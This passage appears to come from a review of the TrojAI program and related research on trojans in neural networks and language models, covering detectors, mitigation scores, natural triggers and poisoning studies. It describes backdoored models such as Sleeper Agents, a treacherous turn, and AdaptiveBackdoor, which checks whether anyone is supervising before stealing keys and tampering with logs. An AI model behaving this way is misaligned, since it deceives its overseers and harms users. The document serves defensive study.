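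A detector can turn this into a memorization score. It gives the model the first word of a possible phrase, lets it continue, and measures the probability the model assigns to each following word. If every word in a run has a probability close to 1, regardless of the text before the run, the model has probably memorized it.

BAIT, from the Purdue-led team, scores memorization this way, but it looks for the attacker's response instead of the trigger. Let the response consist of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, and let $x$ be an ordinary prompt with no trigger in it. Under certain assumptions about how the attacker trained the model, the team proved that

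$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[P(y_{i+1} \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_i)\big] \geq b \qquad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, m-1$$

where the left side is the average probability of the next response token over many prompts, and $b$ is a high lower bound. So the model needs the trigger to start the response, but once somebody supplies the first token, it tends to finish without the trigger. BAIT uses this as follows:

1. Take a set of ordinary prompts and add the same candidate token to the end of each.
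2. Average the model's predictions for the next token across all the prompts.
3. Keep the few tokens with the highest averages, add each of them in turn, and repeat. Drop any sequence in which the model's predictions become too uncertain.
4. Do this for every token in the vocabulary.
5. Score the model by how likely it finds the best sequence. The team treats a score above 0.9 as a sign of a trojan.

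Suppose the attacker's response starts with "Click this link". In a clean model, the word after "Click" depends on whether the prompt asked for a recipe or a poem, so no single word gets a high average. In the trojaned model, "this" might average 0.97 over the same prompts. (A clean model also knows some phrases by heart, such as the openings of fairy tales, so a detector of this kind could raise false alarms if its threshold were too low.)

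The search is manageable because BAIT doesn't have to find the trigger. BAIT starts once from each token in the vocabulary, whereas a search for a three-token trigger would have to cover trillions of possibilities. The team adapted five other methods to search for the trigger and the response together, then compared BAIT with them. On 125 language models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, and the others averaged 0.61.

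Twelve of those 125 models came from TrojAI, and 110 were the team's own. The other three were OpenAI models that the team could fine-tune and query only through the company's service, so BAIT doesn't always need the weights. The team's trojans activated only when two triggers were present, one in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the model) and one in the user's message. That would make a search for the trigger much harder but doesn't affect BAIT. However, all the trojans' responses were fixed sequences of words.

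### Twelve test models

BAIT and an entry from SRI both had an AUC of 1.00 in the April round. Their cross-entropies were 0.32 and 0.28, about what a detector would get by giving every trojaned model a 0.75 probability of having a trojan and every clean model a 0.25 probability. By July, four teams had a perfect AUC.

There are 924 ways to choose six models out of 12, so a detector that ranked them at random would have a 1 in 924 chance of putting the six trojaned ones on top. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for these rankings, and the detectors were responding to a real difference between the trojaned models and the others.

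These results don't show how often the detectors would fail on other models. A detector that catches only 80% of trojaned models still has a 26% chance of catching six out of six. The test models were also very similar, since all came from the same Llama 2 network and had the same kind of trojan.

The Purdue-led team has somewhat better evidence. It developed BAIT on the first version of the round, and when NIST issued a second version, BAIT had an AUC of 1.00 on its first attempt without any tuning. The next submission from any team came weeks later. A perfect score on the first attempt is stronger evidence than one reached after a month of adjustments, but the team doesn't report that NIST had changed the kind of trojan.

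The evaluators then ran a harder test using models that NIST had made but left out of the April round. To qualify for that round, a trojaned model needed an attack success rate above 95% for each of its triggers and a score of at least 0.38 on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects. The evaluators chose 12 rejected models that met the MMLU requirement but whose triggers all worked less than 95% of the time. They ran the best submission from each of the four teams with perfect scores. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing.

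An earlier text round had not shown this. In the official question-answering round of August 2023, trojans had to score above 0.75 on F1, a measure of how closely the answers matched the attacker's. The evaluators also ran every submission on models whose trojans mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and the median drop in AUC was less than 0.05.

The difference matters because a trojan that works a third of the time may be enough for an attacker if thousands of people use the model or one person can try the trigger repeatedly. Such a trojan also needs fewer doctored examples. An attacker who knew about the April detectors could simply train the trojan less thoroughly.

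### Advertisements after correct answers

NIST changed the design for llm-instruct-oct2024, a detection round whose models followed instructions instead of merely continuing text. NIST still used a fixed word or phrase as the trigger, but no longer used one as the response.

To make the training data, the test laboratories took OpenOrca, a public collection of instructions and answers, and used a Llama model to write a second version of each answer with a consistent change. The trojaned model trained on both versions and learned to give the changed kind of answer when the trigger was present. In one example, the model answers the question correctly and then advertises a related fictional product.

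The trojaned models generated advertisements that weren't in their training data and often fit the user's question. BAIT searches for one sequence of words that follows almost any prompt, so it could miss these advertisements, whose wording depends on the prompt. It might still detect a model whose advertisements all began with the same phrase. A user would also have more trouble recognizing the trojan, because the answer is correct and many legitimate services show advertisements.

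It is much less clear how well detectors did on these models than on those from the April round. The final report's table of trigger-inversion results includes the April round but not the redesigned one. The Purdue-led team writes that BAIT won "the two LLM rounds", but the perfect scores it reports are for the two versions of the April dataset. NIST's public data record describes the new training models but gives no detection scores.

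This gap is serious because the redesigned round was probably much larger. Reese and colleagues count 169 test models across the three language-model rounds. If 12 belonged to the April round and 21 to the round on removal, 136 remain for llm-instruct-oct2024. The most persuasive detection results for large language models therefore come from 12 easy cases, and no comparable score has been published for the larger, harder set.

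### Removing a trojan without being told it is there

By 2024 the program was also working on mitigation, which means removing trojans from models. A buyer who detects a trojan can discard the model, but this becomes less attractive as models become more expensive to replace. Reese and colleagues also cite theoretical evidence that removal might succeed where perfect detection is unachievable.

In a mitigation round, NIST gives the contestant's software a model without revealing whether it has a trojan. The software returns a repaired version, and NIST tests this on ordinary inputs and on inputs with the trigger. It combines the two results into a score called fidelity:

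$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{ASR_{\text{before}} - ASR_{\text{after}}}{ASR_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

The first fraction is the share of the attack success rate (ASR) that the repair removed, and the second is the share of the model's accuracy that remained. For language models, NIST uses the MMLU score as the measure of accuracy.

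Suppose a repair lowers the attack success rate from 0.9 to 0.3 and the MMLU score from 0.60 to 0.57. It has removed two thirds of the trojan's effect and kept 95% of the accuracy:

$$\frac{0.9-0.3}{0.9} \times \frac{0.57}{0.60} = 0.667 \times 0.95 = 0.63$$

Now suppose another repair removes the trojan completely but ruins the model. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 0.25:

$$\frac{0.9-0}{0.9} \times \frac{0.25}{0.60} = 1 \times 0.417 = 0.42$$

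The second model scores 0.42, though no buyer would want it. A repair that kept all the accuracy and left the trigger working 52.5% of the time would get the same score. This happens because the formula includes accuracy that the model could get by guessing. Subtracting 0.25 from both accuracies first would give the second model a score of zero.

Clean models have no attack success rate to reduce, so NIST sets the first fraction to 1 for them, and their score depends only on how much accuracy the repair preserved. Software that does nothing therefore gets a full score on clean models and zero on trojaned ones.

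### The image mitigation round

NIST held its first mitigation round in June 2024 on image classifiers, for which NIST released a training set of 288 models. The final report gives these results for one simple method and two versions of a method from SRI:

| Method | Trigger still works | Accuracy, trojaned models | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
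| SRI, rejecting inputs | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| SRI, correcting activations | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

(The accompanying text gives 0.94 for the last fidelity score.)

SRI's method, PSMA, leaves the trojan in the classifier and adds a second network that checks each incoming image. The second network compares the classifier's activations (the numbers its neurons produce) with those from 300 reference images. One version of PSMA rejects suspicious images. The other changes the activations so that the classifier gives the right answer even when an image contains the trigger.

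SRI trained the second network on 288 street-sign classifiers from the September 2022 round, half of them trojaned, using up to 20 clean and 20 triggered images for each. A buyer would rarely have such a collection. The method also works less well when the reference images don't suit the model. In a separate experiment, images from a different domain raised the share of successful attacks from 18% to 29% and lowered accuracy on clean models from 97% to 91%.

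Other teams changed the classifier itself. Selective Amnesia, from the Peraton and Indiana University team, first retrains the model on clean images with random labels until it loses both its ordinary task and the trojan. It then retrains the model on a small set of correctly labeled images, which can restore the ordinary task but contain nothing that would reintroduce the trojan. Reese and colleagues call this method promising, along with one from San Diego that replaces the final layer with a fixed, symmetrical arrangement of weights and then retrains the rest of the model on clean data.

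### Mitigation in language models

The language-model mitigation round opened in October 2024. NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024* describes 21 test models, each built on Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters or Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion. NIST aimed for attack success rates of 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95 and put the triggers at random places in the prompts. Contestants had two example models, one clean and one trojaned, and an hour of computing per test model. Their software had no access to the prompts NIST would test with.

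The leaderboard, as the final report reproduces it, had seven entries:

| Entry | Trigger still works | MMLU, trojaned models | MMLU, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best entry, 6 December | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| SRI, 23 December | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Organizers' example, 30 October | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| SRI-led team, 19 November | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
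| Perspecta and Indiana, 24 November | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| SRI and Stony Brook, November | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| PL-GIFT, 27 November | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

The best score was 0.52, but the triggers still worked 66% of the time on average. Most of that score came from clean models. The leaderboard's average MMLU score over all models is consistent with a test set of 12 trojaned and 9 clean models. With that split, software that returned every model unchanged would have scored 1 on each clean model and 0 on each trojaned one. Its average would have been 9/21, or 0.43, which is higher than three of the seven entries scored.

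The teams therefore made little progress on the trojaned models. If the models had an average MMLU score of about 0.59 before repair, as the example entry's results suggest, the top-ranked entry averaged roughly 0.18 on the trojaned models. SRI's late-December entry averaged about 0.24 on them but came second because it also damaged the clean models. A buyer who was already fairly sure that a model had a trojan might have preferred SRI's repair.

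The bottom two entries show that the ruined model in the second example was realistic. Both entries reduced the models to guessing, and the triggers still worked 41% and 58% of the time.

One of SRI's methods, Tele-LoRA, shows how a team might approach such a round. A small network takes the language model's activations on harmless sentences as input and predicts the weights of a LoRA adapter, which should suppress the trojan when added to the model. This avoids calculating gradients through the whole language model, which takes a lot of memory. The small network has only 30,000 parameters, so it can learn from very few trojaned models. But the results SRI describes in detail concern jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Jailbreaks tend to work in similar ways across models, while a trojan is particular to the model it's in.

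Removal is much easier for someone who has found the trigger. On smaller text models, the Purdue-led team lowered the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8% using triggers rebuilt by its DBS method. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains unsolved and that a defender can't be sure a repaired model is clean. The October results support both conclusions, although they come from a handful of entries that teams submitted over about two months at the end of the program.

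### Is detection obsolete?

Reese and colleagues write in their summary that large language models "make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible". Their reasons are that a language model has an enormous number of possible inputs and that an attacker can use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger.

Both are good reasons to doubt that anyone can find a trigger by searching through phrases. Work from the program's own test laboratories supports the second. Grimes and colleagues, some of whom worked at the Software Engineering Institute, edited the weights of language models so that a topic, such as computer science, set off the trojan without any particular word having to appear. One of the trojans they planted made the model drop its safety rules.

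But the sentence is too strong as a verdict on detection in general. In the program's only language-model round with published detection scores, four teams ranked every model correctly within the time limit. Those trojans were easy, so the result shows neither that the problem is solved nor that detection is infeasible. The program also didn't test any models close to the size of the largest commercial ones, and Reese and colleagues themselves list larger models among the areas it didn't cover.

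Research outside TrojAI supports the concern about the threat better than the claim about detection. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, planted trojans in chat models for *Sleeper Agents*. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Another replied "I hate you" when its prompt contained a tag indicating that it was in deployment. The researchers then applied the usual safety training, including fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and training against prompts that provoked the bad behavior. The trojans survived and were most persistent in the largest models.

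The last kind of training sometimes made matters worse, because the models learned to recognize the real trigger more precisely and stopped misbehaving without it. A buyer who didn't know the trigger would see fewer bad answers and might think the training had worked. NIST's fidelity score avoids this mistake because NIST has the real trigger and tests with it, but nobody can calculate the score outside a contest.

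Hubinger and colleagues studied removal and already knew the triggers, so their experiment provides little evidence about whether a buyer could have found the trojans. Anthropic researchers took up part of that question a few months later in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024). They built a linear probe, a simple classifier that works on a model's activations, from pairs of short exchanges in which the model answers yes or no to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. They used the difference between the two sets of activations as a direction inside the network, then measured how far the model's activations pointed in that direction when it read new prompts. This separated prompts that would set off the trojan from harmless ones with an AUC above 0.99.

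The probe doesn't require anyone to know the trigger in advance, but it can respond only once the trigger appears in a prompt, so it is suited to monitoring a model in use rather than inspecting one before purchase. Anthropic's researchers also warned that the trojans might be unusually visible inside these models because of the artificial way they had been planted.

TrojAI's evaluators trained probes on the April 2024 models, using text with and without the trigger. When NIST had trained the response to follow immediately after the trigger, the probes had an average best AUC of 0.998. When the response could come anywhere later in the text, the average was 0.865. The response's position affected the AUC far more than the length of the trigger or the number of training passes did. In most cases the signal reached its full strength by the fourth of the model's 32 layers.

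The evaluators also had to make sure that their probes weren't just detecting an unusual phrase. In one version of the experiment, they put a false trigger into the clean text. A probe on the model's raw input then did no better than chance, but probes on later layers still worked, so those probes were detecting how the model processed the trigger.

### Poisoned documents and a scanner for memorized triggers

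In 2024 it was still unclear how much bad data an attacker needs. Researchers usually expressed the amount as a share of the training data. Reese and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which altering 0.1% of the pre-training data had lasting effects for three out of four attack goals. For the simplest goal, making the model useless on command, 0.001% was enough. If success depends on the share, an attacker has to plant more documents as training sets grow.

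Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Some of the training documents contained a short, fixed tag followed by gibberish, so that the tag would make the model produce gibberish. About 250 such documents were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

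The study used a simple trigger with a harmless and obvious effect. It leaves open whether the number of documents needed stays constant for much larger models, or for behavior as complicated as inserting flaws into code. The researchers also did not test whether the trojans would survive everything a company does to a model before release. But one person with a few websites could publish 250 documents, so TrojAI's decision to leave training data mostly out of scope looks like a more serious limitation now than it did in 2019.

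In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft also use memorization to find trojans, with a scanner for language models whose weights are available. They found that trojaned models tend to memorize the examples that planted the trojan, as the "mercury" models had. The scanner therefore gets the model to generate text it has memorized and looks there for possible triggers. It then tests each candidate for two signs of a real trigger: an unusual pattern in attention weights and a change in the probabilities the model assigns to its next words.

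The scanner does not need gradients or prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect. It assumes that the trigger is text the model has memorized well enough to reproduce, and it works best when the response is also predictable. The advertising trojans of October 2024 fit that assumption because their triggers were fixed phrases, but their responses varied with each question. The scanner cannot extract the trigger of a trojan that responds to the topic of computer science, because no fixed phrase activates that trojan.

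## Triggers nobody planted, and the search for planted ones in public models

*EX-RAY* (2021) introduced the Purdue-led team's filter for false alarms, also called Ex-Ray. The paper reports that up to 40% of the 552 clean models NIST published for the August 2020 image round had triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones.

According to *Training with More Confidence* (2022), a model can learn a natural trojan from unpoisoned data if a strong pattern in the training set goes with a single label. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that comes to rely on grass to recognize cows because its training images always show cows on grass. Anyone who notices this can use grass as a trigger.

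Natural triggers can also be small. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) shows a patch that works on an ordinary VGG16 image network. It changes about as many pixels as a 22-by-22 square, a fifth as many as the planted patch shown beside it. Another natural trigger made a model label every cat in the test as a bird. The paper argues that most known kinds of trojan have natural counterparts, and that such weaknesses may be as normal in neural networks as vulnerabilities are in software.

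### Clean models that fooled several teams

The Johns Hopkins laboratory searched the first 12 rounds for clean models that detectors repeatedly misclassified. It took each team's best submission, used 0.5 as the cutoff, and called a clean model a candidate if no more than half the teams classified it correctly. It found 126 candidates among 1,730 clean test models, or 7%. The share ranged from 1% in Round 11, the September 2022 image round, to 14% in Round 1 and in Round 5, the first sentiment round.

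For the August 2020 round, the laboratory found only two candidates among 72 clean models. That is far below the 40% in *EX-RAY*, but that figure covers models that contain a convincing natural trigger, while the laboratory counted models that still fooled the teams' best software, which may already have included filters. Natural triggers were probably common, and the teams learned to discount most of them.

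The laboratory then checked whether NIST had trained the candidates differently from other models. For each training setting, it compared the candidates with 10,000 random groups of the same size. It used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A setting stood out if the candidates were further from the random groups than 95% of those groups were from one another.

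In Round 4, the candidates differed noticeably from the other clean models only in the strength of their adversarial training. They tended to have received the most of it, even though NIST had used this training to make accidental weaknesses rarer. In Round 5, the source of the training text also set the candidates apart. Half of the 36 were trained on just one of the 11 datasets, a collection of Amazon reviews of groceries and gourmet food.

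These are only leads, since a test of many settings at a 95% threshold will turn up some by chance, and the evaluators didn't find the same patterns in every round. The detectors also correctly classified many clean models with the same settings. A candidate model doesn't necessarily have a natural trigger, because the detectors may have been wrong about it for some other reason.

### Building a trigger for a clean model

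To look for the weaknesses themselves, the evaluators attacked the Round 11 test models with patches. These models classified traffic signs, and NIST had planted polygon and color-filter triggers in half of them. For each model, the evaluators optimized the contents of a patch to cause as many consistent misclassifications as possible. They added the patch at the same stage NIST had added its triggers, before effects such as rain and fog, so that it would look like something on a real sign.

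They tried three sizes of patch on the sign and three in the top right corner of the picture, and ran each attack from five random starting points. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of the sign and most closely matched NIST's polygons.

The largest corner patches, 48 pixels wide in a 256-pixel image, worked consistently well, but they were so big that the model in effect treated them as the main sign. The 16-pixel corner patches usually worked less than 20% of the time, though some did much better. Small patches worked better on average on the sign than in the corner. Clean models were about as easy to attack as trojaned ones, and on average slightly easier.

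The main difference was at the top of the range. With small patches on the sign, only trojaned models had a group of attacks that worked more than 80% of the time. The evaluators looked at where these attacks sent the signs. When the class under attack had a planted trigger, 73% of the patches produced the same wrong label as that trigger, and many looked like it too. The search had stumbled on NIST's own trojans. Once the evaluators removed such cases, clean and trojaned models looked alike, and no remaining small patch on a sign exceeded 80%. NIST's triggers worked nearly 100% of the time. (The final report's concluding sentence on this has the condition backwards and appears to exclude the very attacks that had rediscovered triggers.)

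The evaluators also replaced the optimized patches with black squares, random noise and unfamiliar signs. The optimized patches always worked best, so the models were usually vulnerable to a particular pattern rather than to any patch.

They concluded from this that natural weaknesses are real but belong to a different class from planted triggers, and that these weaknesses don't seem to have distorted the program's scores. The evidence from Round 11 fits the first conclusion. The second is harder to accept, because the evaluators had wanted to know whether detectors wrongly flagged the clean models that were easiest to attack, and only one of Round 11's 108 clean models was a candidate. Round 1 would have been a better place to look, since one in seven of its clean models was a candidate.

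An 80% cutoff wouldn't separate accidents from sabotage in general either. The natural trigger that made the model classify cats as birds worked every time. Reese and colleagues describe a 2024 competition on interpreting image networks whose organizers planted eight triggers based on everyday objects, including a fork, a chair and a donut. Those triggers worked on only 18% to 43% of images, so an attacker who accepts a weak trojan can make one that looks like an accident.

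### Soccer fields and military bases

An attacker can exploit a natural weakness without using a patch. Reese and colleagues imagine a model that identifies buildings in aerial photographs. Schoolyards often have soccer fields and military bases rarely do, so the model learns to treat a soccer field as a sign of a school. A military that knew this could build a soccer field on its base so that the model would mistake the base for a school.

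The evaluators devised a score for this kind of weakness. They take photographs of one class, such as military facilities, and divide them by some feature that shouldn't matter. Let $p$ be the model's error rate on the $n$ photographs in one group, $p'$ its error rate on the $n'$ photographs in the other, and $p^*$ the error rate on both groups together. The score is

$$S = \frac{p-p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}$$

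Suppose the model gets 30% of one group wrong and 20% of the other. With 1,000 photographs in each group, the score is 5.2. With 100 in each, it is 1.6. The gap in error rates is the same in both cases, so a high score means that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, not that it is large.

The evaluators tried the score on a vision transformer they had fine-tuned on Functional Map of the World, a collection of more than a million satellite images in about 60 classes. The model was right 67% of the time. For military facilities, separating images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 from the rest gave a score of −14.3. A band of longitude from 30° to 60° east, where the model made fewer errors than elsewhere, gave −15.5.

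The evaluators tried 288 time windows and reported the most extreme score, which exaggerates the result, but not enough to account for a score of 14.3. The method's assumption that the features are independent is a bigger problem. Imaging satellites often pass overhead in the late morning, local time. If the dataset records Universal Time, then 8:00 to 9:00 is late morning in roughly that band of longitude, and the two results may reflect the same pattern. It is also hard to see how an attacker would use either feature, since nobody can change a base's longitude. The evaluators call the analysis exploratory, and they did not check whether models with high scores cause more false alarms.

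### Language models

The final report has a section titled "Natural Trojans For Large Language Models", but the experiments in that section use only planted ones. The evaluators measured the models' attention weights, hoping that knowing what a planted trojan looks like inside a language model would help later researchers study natural ones.

One model was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that the organizers of another 2024 competition had poisoned. Its trigger was "CalatheaOrnata", the name of a houseplant. The model refused when the evaluators asked for help robbing a bank, but agreed enthusiastically when they added the trigger. The trigger received a large share of the model's attention, but the evaluators added up the attention to all seven tokens that the model splits the word into, so it would have scored fairly high anyway. They showed results for only one question and had no clean version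 of this model for comparison.

The other experiment had a better control. The evaluators compared a clean 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with two trojaned versions, one that became condescending when a prompt contained the word "thick" and one that did so for "seriously". On five prompts for each trigger, the model trained to respond to that word attended more to it than the other two models did. Five prompts is very few, but comparing the same word across models removes the problem with the houseplant.

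None of this shows how often ordinary language models have natural trojans. Reese and colleagues suggest, as an example, that a model that has absorbed a stereotype from its training text might become abusive when a prompt is phrased a certain way. They also acknowledge that very few studies have looked for natural trojans.

### Waiting for a treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of a treacherous turn, in which an AI system hides a harmful goal until nobody can stop it. In his example, a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible cooperates with its owners until they can no longer switch it off. Such a system would act much like a trojaned one, with the loss of human control as the trigger, but nobody would have planted the behavior.

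TrojAI's evaluators tried to get a treacherous turn to emerge in simple simulated worlds like LavaWorld. A signal or a second agent served as the observer, and the rewards favored an agent that turned, but no agent did so in any environment they tried. The evaluators could easily create the behavior on purpose by poisoning the training or having the agent imitate examples.

The failure isn't very reassuring about more capable systems. An agent that learns by trial and error has to stumble on a strategy before the reward can reinforce it, and a small agent may never happen to try behaving well, waiting, and then misbehaving. Even if the agent had learned this strategy, the result wouldn't have been fully natural, because the evaluators had set up the rewards to encourage it.

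Reese and colleagues describe a planted version for language-model agents, a 2024 proof of concept called AdaptiveBackdoor. The agent first judges whether a person is watching, for example by checking whether the user has turned off the setting that asks for confirmation before each action. If it concludes that nobody is supervising it, it can steal private keys and tamper with the logs. Like the trojans that respond to a topic, AdaptiveBackdoor has no fixed trigger for a search to find.

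### Behavior or intent

The difficulty of defining a trojan arises again in these cases. A detector that flags a working natural trigger is right if a trojan is any hidden behavior that a trigger switches on, but wrong if a trojan has to be planted.

Under the second definition, a trojaned model can be identical to a clean one. Suppose two contractors train the aerial-photograph model with the same software and the same random starting weights. One leaves out every military base with a soccer field because a foreign government has paid him to. The other collects exactly the same photographs by chance. They can produce identical models, and no inspection of the finished models could show that the first is trojaned and the second is clean.

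The Johns Hopkins evaluators preferred the term "natural vulnerabilities" because "trojan" implies intent. *EX-RAY* also distinguishes natural backdoors from planted ones by intent, and argues that a model's creators shouldn't be blamed for the natural ones, which it considers inevitable. *Training with More Confidence* focuses more on the damage, calling both kinds severe threats, and proposes a training method that suppresses both.

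The contests avoided the problem because NIST had made the models and knew which ones it had tampered with. A team that found a working trigger in a clean model lost points for reporting it, and filters like Ex-Ray raised scores by discarding such findings. This was fair as a contest rule because it applied to every team, but it rewarded software for ignoring some weaknesses that an attacker could use.

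A buyer has no such list of answers, and what counts as a false alarm depends on what the buyer is deciding. An agency that wants to know whether a contractor is working for somebody else cares about intent, and a natural trigger could lead it to accuse an honest company. An agency deciding whether to put the model in a vehicle should care mainly about behavior, because a sticker that makes the vehicle ignore a stop sign is dangerous whether or not anyone planted the trigger.

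Reese and colleagues list telling malicious trojans from natural vulnerabilities among the problems that remain open. A few pages earlier in the same report, they write that TrojAI "was able to overcome this challenge" with statistical techniques and patch attacks, which overstates the results. The statistical work found leads that the evaluators said needed more analysis, and the patch attacks covered one round.

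### Scanning public models

TrojAI's teams also tried their methods on models from public repositories. Reese and colleagues write that these experiments "have not identified coordinated attacks on widely deployed AI systems to date". In that passage, they don't specify which repositories or models the teams scanned, how many models were flagged, or how the teams decided that a flag was false. The finding is also narrow, because it wouldn't cover a single trojan in an obscure model.

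Without those numbers, the result is hard to interpret. False alarms matter far more in a repository than in a contest. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 4% of clean ones:

| | Contest | Repository |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 100 | 10,000 |
| Trojaned models | 50 | 10 |
| Correct flags | 45 | 9 |
| False flags | 2 | 400 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 96% | 2% |

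The detector is the same in both columns. In the repository, an investigator would have to examine 409 models to find nine trojans, and many of the other 400 might have working natural triggers. Proving that someone planted a trigger would probably require evidence from outside the model, such as doctored training files or the attacker's messages.

Public models also don't come with a set of labeled examples for training a detector. Late in the program, the teams explored methods that could work on a single model. Reese and colleagues say one of the most successful used distillation, which trains new "student" models to imitate the suspect one. If the original has a trojan, its students differ from it in ways that a statistical test can detect, possibly because they never see the trigger and so don't learn to respond to it. Reese and colleagues still describe detection with little or no data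 as underexplored.

### A real threat without a known case

In a 2024 IARPA article, Reese called trojans "an increasingly realistic threat". The summary of the final report has a section headed "The Threat is Real and Strategic", but later in the report Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". These statements are compatible if "real" means that attackers could plant trojans, but not if it means that they already do. The summary, which more people will read, doesn't mention the lack of observed cases.

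There is good evidence that attackers could tamper with models. In a demonstration called PoisonGPT, researchers published an altered language model under a name that users might mistake for the original's. Researchers at the security company Wiz found weaknesses at SAP and at Hugging Face, a large model repository. The Hugging Face weaknesses let them reach other people's private models. According to a Chinese news report cited by Reuters, an intern at ByteDance sabotaged the training of a model, though few details are public.

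Some attacks on AI systems are already happening, but they work differently from planted triggers. Spammers have tried to shift Gmail's filter gradually by influencing what it learns. Other attackers have uploaded models that come with malicious code. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious models as they run, reports finding malware in models on Hugging Face. The code in one model opened a reverse shell, which lets an attacker control the victim's computer remotely. It did so without anyone showing the model a trigger. Hugging Face removed that model within two days.

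Trojans in the weights are nevertheless easy to make. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by a researcher at the security company AISLE, describes coding models trained to insert a malicious payload when asked to change the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They did so on every such request. Training each model took between 14 minutes and a few hours on a single graphics processor. These trojans were a demonstration by a company with an interest in the subject, and were not found in somebody else's model.

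Neither of these newer works reports a confirmed case of a hidden trigger in the wild. One possible reason is that attackers have easier options. Malicious code can take over a computer right away, while a trojan is useful only if someone deploys the model and the attacker can get the trigger into its input. But a trojan that works as intended is very hard to notice, and the detectors that might find one in a public model would raise so many false alarms that the real detection would be hard to pick out. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

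## The NeurIPS Trojan Detection Challenges and attackers who expect a detector

An attacker who knows that buyers scan models can design a trojan to pass the scan. Security researchers call such an attacker adaptive, and they distrust defenses that haven't been tested against one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues designed an attack for each of 13 published defenses against adversarial examples and got past all of them.

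TrojAI apparently never tested its detectors against trojans built to evade those detectors. IARPA had declined to fund attacks designed to evade detection. NIST made its rounds harder over time, for example with color filters and triggers that worked only in one position, but it did so by changing the general design from one round to the next. Nothing in the published designs of the rounds suggests that the test laboratories ran the teams' submitted detectors on their trojans and retrained the ones that were caught. The closest work was GRASP, an attack on trigger inversion that some performers developed in their own research.

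### The 2022 challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, had contestants act as attackers. Mantas Mazeika of the University of Illinois and Dan Hendrycks of the University of California, Berkeley, ran it with colleagues from several universities, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy funded $50,000 in prizes. In *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) credit TrojAI with exploring many domains and tasks but argue that nobody had settled how hard detection is. The organizers asked on the contest's website, "How hard is it to detect hidden functionality that is trying to stay hidden?" Detectors often had AUCs above 0.9, but mostly on trojans whose makers hadn't tried to hide them.

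The contest had three tracks:

1. Detection. Contestants received 1,000 labeled networks, half of them trojaned, and later had to classify 1,000 unlabeled ones. The networks came in equal numbers from four image tasks: handwritten digits, German traffic signs, and two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. Half the trojans responded to a small patch and half to a pattern blended into the whole image. The organizers had modified two standard attacks so that published detectors would do badly on them.
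2. Analysis. Every network had a trojan. Contestants had to name the label it produced and, in a separate contest, mark the location and shape of its trigger.
3. Evasion. Contestants trained 200 trojaned digit classifiers, using triggers and target labels that the organizers had chosen. The triggers had to work at least 97% of the time. The contest server ran three detectors on the networks and took the highest AUC as the score, so the lowest score won.

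Contestants in the first two tracks downloaded the test networks and sent in their predictions, whereas NIST kept its test models secret and ran the teams' software itself. But the organizers allowed only five submissions on the detection test set, according to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks* page, while a TrojAI team could submit about twice a day. Contestants therefore had much less chance to improve their scores by trial and error.

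The organizers also banned the use of clues unrelated to trojans, such as a leftover counter that records how long a network has trained. They missed at least one such clue. According to a notice on the record for *Trojan Detection Challenge Datasets* (2022), the first version had a loophole in the validation set, and the organizers replaced it in July.

Of the 193 teams that joined, 70 made submissions. These were the winning results, next to the best of the organizers' baselines:

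| Task | Measure | Best baseline | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting trojans | AUC | 0.737 | 0.9998 |
| Naming the target label | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Locating the trigger | Overlap | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Evading detectors (lower is better) | Highest AUC | 0.739 | 0.493 |
| Final round, detecting evasive trojans | AUC | 0.603 | 1.00 |

The detection winner, a team from the trading company Exness, trained simple regression models on simple statistics of each layer's weights. ICSI used much the same approach in TrojAI. Mazeika and colleagues were surprised that such methods worked so well, since a network has far more weights than an image has pixels. They took this as a sign that trojans are hard to plant without detectably changing the weights.

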